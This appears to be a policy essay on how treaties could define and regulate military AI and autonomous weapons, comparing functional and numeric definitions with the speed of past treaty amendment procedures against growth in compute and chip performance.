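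The 2024 statement is worded so broadly that the Soviet Union's Perimeter system would arguably have satisfied it. The Soviet Union reportedly built Perimeter to pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership failed, but people still had to launch the missiles.

Neither country can inspect the other's command system to see whether it keeps the promise, and Biden has since left office. But each has its own reasons not to let software start a nuclear war. The statement is good evidence that rivals can agree on a limit defined by function rather than by a number when neither wants to break it, but weaker evidence that they could do the same for drones, which both countries want to make more autonomous.

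### Do functions age?

The argument that a functional definition will outlast a number has four premises:

- The danger of an autonomous weapon comes from what it does, especially attacking a target that no person chose.
- A functional definition contains no technical quantity, so technical progress can't make it obsolete.
- Its words will sort future weapons in much the same way as today's.
- Governments can tell whether a particular weapon fits the words.

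The strongest argument for defining military AI by function is that the definition can survive technical progress. The US definition can cover both a gun from 1980 and a drone from 2025. The chemical and biological weapons conventions similarly define forbidden agents largely by purpose, so they can cover substances that nobody had made when the treaties were written.

It is less certain that the danger comes from the function. The Phalanx meets most definitions of an autonomous weapon but usually fires at missiles, far from civilians. A drone with a human pilot can do much more harm. Supporters of a functional definition can reply that it only has to identify the weapons that need rules, and the rules can treat a ship's gun like the Phalanx differently from a weapon that hunts people.

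The weakest part of the argument is the meaning of its terms. Sari shows that "select" has at least two readings. An operator might choose a category, such as enemy tanks, and the weapon might then find a particular tank. If selection includes both steps, the weapon has not selected the target on its own, but if it means only the second step, the weapon has, and the definition ignores the operator's choice of category.

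"Human intervention" becomes just as unclear when AI proposes the targets. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI notes that targeting software raises many of the same concerns as weapons that act without further human intervention, which have historically been the focus of the CCW talks. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target marked by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military disputed the report and said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. If the report is right, a person intervened before each attack but contributed very little to choosing the target.

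A company could take advantage of this by adding an approval button to an otherwise autonomous weapon, much as Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 to make a chip it could legally export. The weapon would then fall outside the definition but work almost as before. So functional definitions can become outdated too, as machines do more and more of the work that leads up to the human's approval.

Drafters could respond by defining the intervention more precisely. Sari proposes focusing on how the operator and the system divide the work. A treaty could state what the operator must know about the target, how much time they must have and whether they must be able to stop the attack. Some of these conditions would require numbers again, but these would describe people and so would change slowly.

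In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair said that the experts' report already requires control and human judgment. Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that these words create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. More precise wording would have made that disagreement harder to avoid.

Verification is the other serious problem. Researchers are developing ways to explain how an AI model works internally, but Fujimoto and Benz conclude that these methods can't yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept. Türkiye insisted that the report should not require states to share source code or training data. Some participants in the January consultation worried about continuous updates and wanted the text to require new training and technical support after each modification.

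Some physical signs would help. If a weapon has a target-seeking camera but no radio receiver or cable, nobody can intervene after launch. But a receiver doesn't prove that a person controls the weapon, because it may still attack without waiting for a signal.

Battlefield evidence can also be inconclusive. A UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in March 2020 and described the drones as having a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari points out that, even if accurate, this account doesn't establish that the drones completed the whole process of choosing and approving targets on board.

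A treaty can be useful even if verification is poor. Lamberth and Scharre note that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions require states to be open about destroying their stockpiles but don't require formal inspections. Those weapons are recognisable once someone finds them. With an autonomous weapon, a rival may be unable to tell whether a violation has occurred, which makes it harder to deter violations by threatening to respond in kind.

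### Rules on use

A treaty could avoid part of this problem by regulating how armies use autonomous weapons rather than which ones they may own. It could require commanders to limit the area, duration and types of target for each attack, and to stop the weapon if conditions change. These duties would still apply after a software update. The treaty could also define autonomous weapons more broadly, since covering a weapon would not mean banning it.

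Investigators could look for violations in mission records, video and testimony, but the army under investigation would control most of that evidence. A wrecked drone may not show whether its operator approved the target. Rules on use remove the need to inspect every weapon in advance, but they leave much the same problem of verification afterwards.

Rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances also have a poor record in wartime. Lamberth and Scharre found that countries have generally complied better with complete bans than with such rules, which include the old restrictions on submarines and bombing from the air. Germany and Britain began the Second World War by limiting their bombing to military targets. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint collapsed. An autonomous weapon that misidentified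 its target could set off the same reaction, and the other side would have little reason to believe it was an accident.

Lamberth and Scharre also cite James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. A rule on use may therefore fail within weeks of a war starting, even if its meaning has not changed for decades.

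In a working paper for the experts' final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. States could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not against a house that soldiers happen to occupy. The ban is simple, and neither rule depends on chip speed or model size. But an army could retrain a drone's tank detector to recognise people, and an inspector looking at the drone from the outside would see no difference.

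## How treaty definitions are revised, and whether revision can keep up

Advances in chips make the numbers in a definition outdated, and advances in software do the same to terms such as "human intervention", so the parties to a treaty on military AI would have to revise its definitions from time to time. Some existing treaties require dozens of governments to ratify a change, while others need only a vote or a meeting of two delegations. Agreed changes have taken from six months to almost eleven years to enter into force, and some never have.

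How long a revision can take before the definition is outdated depends on what the treaty measures. A threshold set at ten times the current level lasts about 17 months if it measures training compute and about 57 months if it measures a chip's performance.

### Changes that governments have to ratify

In July 2005, the parties to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material unanimously adopted an amendment. It extended the 1980 convention to nuclear facilities and to material that countries use, store or move at home, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC 2016). Two-thirds of the parties had to accept the amendment before it could take effect. It entered into force on 8 May 2016, 30 days after acceptances reached the required 102 out of 152, according to the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA (2016). The IAEA noted that many countries were still not parties to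 the amendment. At current rates, AI training compute would grow about 37 million-fold in the nearly 11 years between the amendment's adoption and its entry into force.

The 1999 revision of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe never took effect. The original treaty, signed in 1990, set equal limits on the tanks, artillery and aircraft of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, more than a year before the treaty fully entered into force. In November 1999 the parties agreed on an adapted version with a limit for each country, which all 30 of them had to ratify. NATO members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine approved the new text. Russia left the original treaty in 2023.

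A protocol on autonomous weapons under the CCW would probably go through a milder form of the same procedure. CCW members adopted the stricter landmine protocol in May 1996, and it entered into force 31 months later, in December 1998, once 20 states had consented.

### Silence as consent

Shipping regulators had the same trouble in the 1960s. Changes to the 1960 convention on safety at sea needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough. Later shipping conventions use a procedure called tacit acceptance. The parties adopt a technical change by a two-thirds vote at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, and it takes effect on a set date unless enough of them object. Under the main convention on pollution from ships, a change can be blocked by a third of the parties or by parties whose fleets make up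 half of the world's tonnage.

After the oil tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in November 2002, governments brought forward the date for retiring single-hull tankers. They adopted the change in December 2003, and it took effect in April 2005. Those 16 months are the shortest period the convention allows, because it requires at least ten months for objections and another six before a change takes effect.

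A government is bound by a change unless it objects in time, so a slow parliament no longer holds up everyone else. Few governments object to changes in shipping rules, partly because ships call at many ports and their owners want the same rules in all of them. Armies have no comparable reason to want uniform rules.

### The list of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, and a separate annex lists the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Article XV makes the main text very hard to amend, because a majority of all parties must vote for the change, none may vote against it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. States can change the list of chemicals without ratification.

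States first used this procedure to revise the list after the attempted murder of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England in March 2018. The poison was a novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that were not on the list. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of them. The dates come from Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) and from *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) by the OPCW, the convention's agency.

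| Step | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| States submit a proposal | – | 16 Oct 2018 |
| The agency's head evaluates it | 60 days from receipt | Mid-Dec 2018 |
| The Executive Council makes a recommendation | 90 days from receipt | 14 Jan 2019 |
| Any party may object | 90 days | Russia objected, 9 Apr 2019 |
| If anyone objects, all the parties decide | Next yearly session | 27 Nov 2019 |
| The agency's head notifies the parties | – | 10 Dec 2019 |
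| The change enters into force | 180 days | 7 June 2020 |

The procedure took 600 days. Without Russia's objection, the change would have taken effect around October 2019. But the objection only moved the decision to the yearly conference of all the parties, where a two-thirds vote is enough if consensus fails. The Executive Council had earlier voted down a separate Russian proposal. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia changed its position after states accepted its proposal. The conference adopted the original proposal and a modified version of Russia's by consensus.

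National law can still add a delay. Australia changed its regulations in time for 7 June 2020, according to *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*, from its safeguards office, ASNO. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) lists the same treaty changes as in force for Canada only from 5 February 2021.

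The list had not changed since 1997, although authors had been describing novichoks in print for years. Kelle notes that the agency's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011 but could not confirm what the substances were. The procedure started only after an attack, so the deadlines were not the main reason the list was out of date.

The list was also out of date again within weeks. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not itself on the list. This gap did less damage than one in the American chip rules would, because the convention's general ban relies on a functional definition, which still covered the poison. The list determines what states must declare.

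### Adjustment by vote

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has separate procedures for adjusting the limits on chemicals it already covers and for adding new chemicals. Parties can adjust the limits without ratification. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developed countries voting and a majority of the developing ones. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after official notice. In practice the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, but a lone objector knows that the others could outvote it.

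In June 1990 the parties used both procedures at the same meeting in London. They tightened the limits on chemicals the treaty already covered, and those changes entered into force in March 1991, after eight months. The amendment that added new chemicals needed ratification and took 25 months.

An AI treaty could copy this arrangement, but the American experience with chip controls suggests that the faster procedure would often not cover the changes needed. BIS replaced link speed with performance density in 2023 and restricted memory speed in 2025. Both changes introduced a new measure, so both would have needed the slow procedure under the Montreal rules.

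### Two governments and a commission

New START, the American and Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, set up a Bilateral Consultative Commission that was supposed to meet at least twice a year. The commission could change the treaty's protocol, which contained the definitions and inspection procedures, as long as the change didn't affect either side's substantive rights or obligations. These changes required no waiting period or ratification, so in principle this was the fastest procedure of all. The commission handled matters such as how many missile test flights the two countries would exchange data on each year.

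New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission could not proceed if either side refused to take part. Russia postponed a session due to open in Cairo on 29 November 2022, suspended its participation in the treaty three months later, and never returned to the commission. The treaty expired in February 2026.

### A yearly list without a treaty

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which is not a treaty, has 42 members, including the United States and Russia but not China. They agree by consensus on lists of military and dual-use goods, and each then puts the lists into its own export law. Experts work on the entries during the year, and members settle them at a plenary meeting, usually in December. The American limits on computer exports after 2006 went through this procedure.

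Since 2022, Russia has used the consensus rule to block new entries. The yearly updates have continued, so the omissions can be easy to miss. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports updated entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* says that members could still make small updates but that a Russian veto stopped several additions. The law firm Covington, in *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026), says the blocked controls covered emerging technologies. The procedure can therefore still produce minor revisions, but it is failing for the technologies that change fastest.

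Some governments have adopted the blocked controls anyway. The European Commission may update the EU's list to match commitments that member states have accepted in multilateral export control arrangements, but it generally can't add controls of its own. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the Commission treated the blocked items as such commitments and added quantum computers, advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. By then, more than half of the EU's members had their own extra controls, and the Commission warned that exporters could ship goods through whichever country had the weakest rules. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reports that American and European officials had also discussed excluding Russia or carrying on without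 it.

Even uncontested decisions take time to become law. The members agreed on their 2025 changes on 4 December that year. The EU's version, which again added some advanced chips, took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the export software company AEB. The process took more than eleven months, and governments update the list every year.

### What the intervals leave

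The table assumes that states set the threshold at ten times the current level on the day they agree on it. The last two columns show how many months would remain between the change taking effect and the technology reaching the threshold.

| Case | Who could block it | Months from agreement to force | Left for training compute | Left for chip performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted European forces treaty, 1999 | Any of 30 parties | Never in force | 0 | 0 |
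| Nuclear material convention, 2005 | A third of parties, by not ratifying | 130 | 0 | 0 |
| CCW landmine protocol, 1996 | Any party, before adoption | 31 | 0 | 26 |
| Tanker rules, 2003 | A third of parties, or half of world tonnage | 16 | 1 | 41 |
| Wassenaar list of 2025, in EU law | Any member | 11.5 | 6 | 46 |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment, 1990 | A large minority of parties | 8 | 9 | 49 |
| Wassenaar computer limit of 2011, in US law | Any member | 7 | 10 | 50 |
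| Chemical weapons list, 2019 | Over a third of parties voting | 6 | 11 | 51 |

Any of these procedures except the two slowest could keep a limit on chip performance up to date. A limit on training compute would be much harder to maintain. A tenfold margin lasts 17 months, and the chemical weapons procedure took longer than that, counting from the day of the proposal. If the cap had to fall as algorithms became more efficient, even the tanker procedure would produce each new number too late.

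Parties would also have to repeat the procedure indefinitely. The Montreal Protocol is probably the best record of parties adjusting a treaty's numbers by agreement. They did so five times between 1990 and 1999, or once every 28 months on average. That would be often enough for chips, but training compute would grow about 43-fold between rounds.

### Thresholds that move without a meeting

Treaty members could avoid repeatedly renegotiating the threshold by tying it to the current leading models, for example by keeping it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

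Nobody can know an indexed line in advance, because a developer planning a six-month run can't tell whether a rival will finish a larger one first. Governments could also manipulate the index. If the largest run used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the line would be at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A state that used ten times as much compute on a single useless run would raise the line tenfold and exempt its smaller models from the rule. This would be expensive, but perhaps worth it to a large military power. A state could also keep the line low by hiding its biggest run.

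Using the tenth-largest run of the previous year would make both tricks harder, but it would also make the index more out of date. Even a threshold set each January at a tenth of the leader's compute would equal only a fiftieth of it by December.

Alternatively, drafters could write expected growth in training compute into the treaty, for instance by having the threshold rise fivefold each year. This is much clearer, and nobody can manipulate it, but the drafters' forecast may be wrong. If training compute grew only 2.5× a year, the threshold would be 32 times too high after five years, while a fixed threshold would be almost 100 times too low. Under these assumptions, even a rough forecast is better than none, because a fixed threshold is the better choice only if growth falls below about 2.2× a year.

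Both designs suit a reporting requirement better than a ban, because a ban whose threshold rises with the leading models never stops anyone from building a more powerful model.

### Scheduled reviews

Many treaties require the parties to meet and review them at fixed intervals. A review puts a subject on the agenda but doesn't oblige anyone to agree. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, has a review conference about every five years. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document, and disputes also derailed the 2026 conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

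What happens when a review fails therefore matters more than how often reviews take place. In October 2008 governments agreed to lower the limit on sulphur in ships' fuel from 4.5 to 3.5 per cent in 2012 and to 0.5 per cent in 2020. They also agreed to review by 2018 whether refineries could supply enough of the cleaner fuel. If not, they could delay the final cut until 2025. In 2016 they decided to keep the 2020 date. Because the 0.5 per cent limit would take effect unless governments acted to delay it, states that preferred the old limit gained nothing by stalling.

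A treaty on AI could use the same method, with a yearly review and a default number for each year. But the defaults would be contentious, because the parties would negotiate five or ten thresholds at once, most of them for technology that nobody had seen. Each review would also give a dissatisfied government a chance to reopen other parts of the treaty.

### Expiry dates, and why states want them

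A more drastic solution is to let the treaty, or just the threshold, expire. In the random sample of agreements studied in *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016), the typical agreement has a finite duration. More than 80 per cent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones set an end date. About 70 per cent of the sample let members withdraw, but only 19 per cent contain escape clauses, which let a state suspend its obligations in special circumstances.

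Koremenos's earlier article *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) explains why. A state that can't tell how an agreement will affect it in ten years may refuse to sign a permanent one, even if it would gain at first. An end date insures the state against a bad outcome by letting it renegotiate. In the article's random sample, states used end dates more when uncertainty was high and when they were risk-averse, and less when such provisions were burdensome.

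The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits this account. The United States and the Soviet Union, which would keep their nuclear weapons, wanted it to be permanent, but Italy and West Germany, which were giving up the option of building any, did not. They compromised on a term of 25 years, and in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

The future of military AI is extremely uncertain, which favours a short treaty term. But renegotiating is very difficult, judging by thirteen years of talks in Geneva, and that favours a long one. A state might accept a short term more readily if the treaty also included an easy way to renew it.

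New START's original ten-year term was due to end on 5 February 2021, and the treaty allowed a single extension of up to five years by simple agreement. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to extend it on 26 January, and the extension took effect on 3 February. Five years later, the treaty could not be extended again and no successor was ready, so its limits lapsed.

If a treaty has an expiry date, a government that wants to be free of its limit only has to wait. Drafters could reduce this advantage by having only the threshold expire, with a stricter one replacing it. If a cap on training compute fell tenfold whenever the parties failed to renew it, the states with the largest programmes would have the strongest reason to negotiate a renewal, but also the strongest reason not to sign the treaty in the first place.

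### A technical body that sets the number

If full conferences are too slow, the parties could let a smaller body of experts change the numbers. In principle, this separates technical questions from political ones. In the chemical weapons case, the agency's staff judged that one of the five parts of Russia's proposal did not meet the conditions for listing. Kelle writes that the Executive Council rejected the whole package largely for that reason. Russia could reasonably think that the staff's technical judgement had a political result.

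Governments compete for seats on the bodies that help revise treaty definitions. The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 41 seats, divided among regions, and in November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to it for the first time. An AI body would also have difficulty finding independent experts, because many of the people who understand frontier training runs work for a few companies, most of them American or Chinese.

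Parliaments lose control as well. The EU has tried to limit this loss for its dual-use list by giving the European Parliament and the member governments two months to object to each update, though they can't rewrite it. The Commission's power to make updates also lasts only five years at a time. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts seven uses of the power, six of them to update the list, and asks for a "tacit extension" of five more years. The law required this report by December 2025, nine months before the power was due to run out, but the Commission dated it 24 July 2026. An expiry date meant to make legislators reconsider can become a formality if renewal is automatic.

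In 2006 a US federal appeals court also raised a constitutional objection. It held that a decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, was a political commitment and not law that American courts could enforce. One reason was that treating the decision as law would let an international body legislate for the United States. The case did not concern the protocol's formal adjustments, but a treaty body that set binding AI thresholds would invite the same challenge.

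### A reporting band below the limit

The parties could also leave the limit alone for longer if states had to report any model or chip in a band just below it. These reports would show how close the technology was to the limit, when the limit needed changing, and how developers were adapting to it. American exporters became subject to a similar requirement in 2023, when they had to start notifying BIS of weaker chips.

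The band has to start far enough below the limit to give warning for as long as a revision takes. If a revision takes 20 months, as it did for the chemical weapons list, training compute will grow about 14-fold in that time, so the band should start at roughly a fourteenth of the limit. For chip performance, which grows more slowly, it could start at a little under half the limit.

A reporting band below the limit creates a second, lower threshold, and designers can stay below it, as Nvidia did with the H20. But a state that did so under a treaty would give up more computing power than one that only stayed under the limit. Reporting also reveals military plans, so governments might demand a narrow band, while inspectors would want a wide one.

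### Whether major powers would delegate a military limit

All the faster procedures take some control away from individual governments, and the major powers would probably not accept this for their armed forces. New START's commission could not change substantive obligations. The Chemical Weapons Convention's simplified procedure excludes the rules on challenge inspections, the most intrusive kind, which one state can demand on another's territory. In both treaties the negotiators kept a veto, or close to one, over what mattered most to them. The outcome of the CCW conference in November 2026 supports the same conclusion, and Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere.

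The chemical weapons list is the best example of major powers agreeing to be bound by revisions they might oppose. The United States, Russia and China all belong to a treaty in which two-thirds of the parties voting can add a nerve agent to the list and bind the rest. But they had already renounced chemical weapons, so adding a chemical increases what they must declare and open to inspection without banning any weapon they were allowed to have. If a treaty used an AI threshold to separate legal weapons from illegal ones, every change to the threshold would alter what an army could own.

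A right to opt out would make delegation easier for states to accept. The international whaling convention lets a three-quarters majority change its rules within months, but a member that objects in time is exempt from the change. Norway objected to the 1982 ban on commercial whaling and still hunts whales legally. An AI treaty with this clause might attract the major powers, but each of them could then opt out of any revision that affected it.

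Delegation is more plausible for numbers that only trigger a duty to report, and for the technical rules on how to measure a chip or a training run. Governments lose little if others change these numbers and rules, which go out of date fastest. States could keep the prohibition in the main text, where changing it would need everyone's consent. But if the prohibition is written as a number, the most important number would then be the slowest to change.
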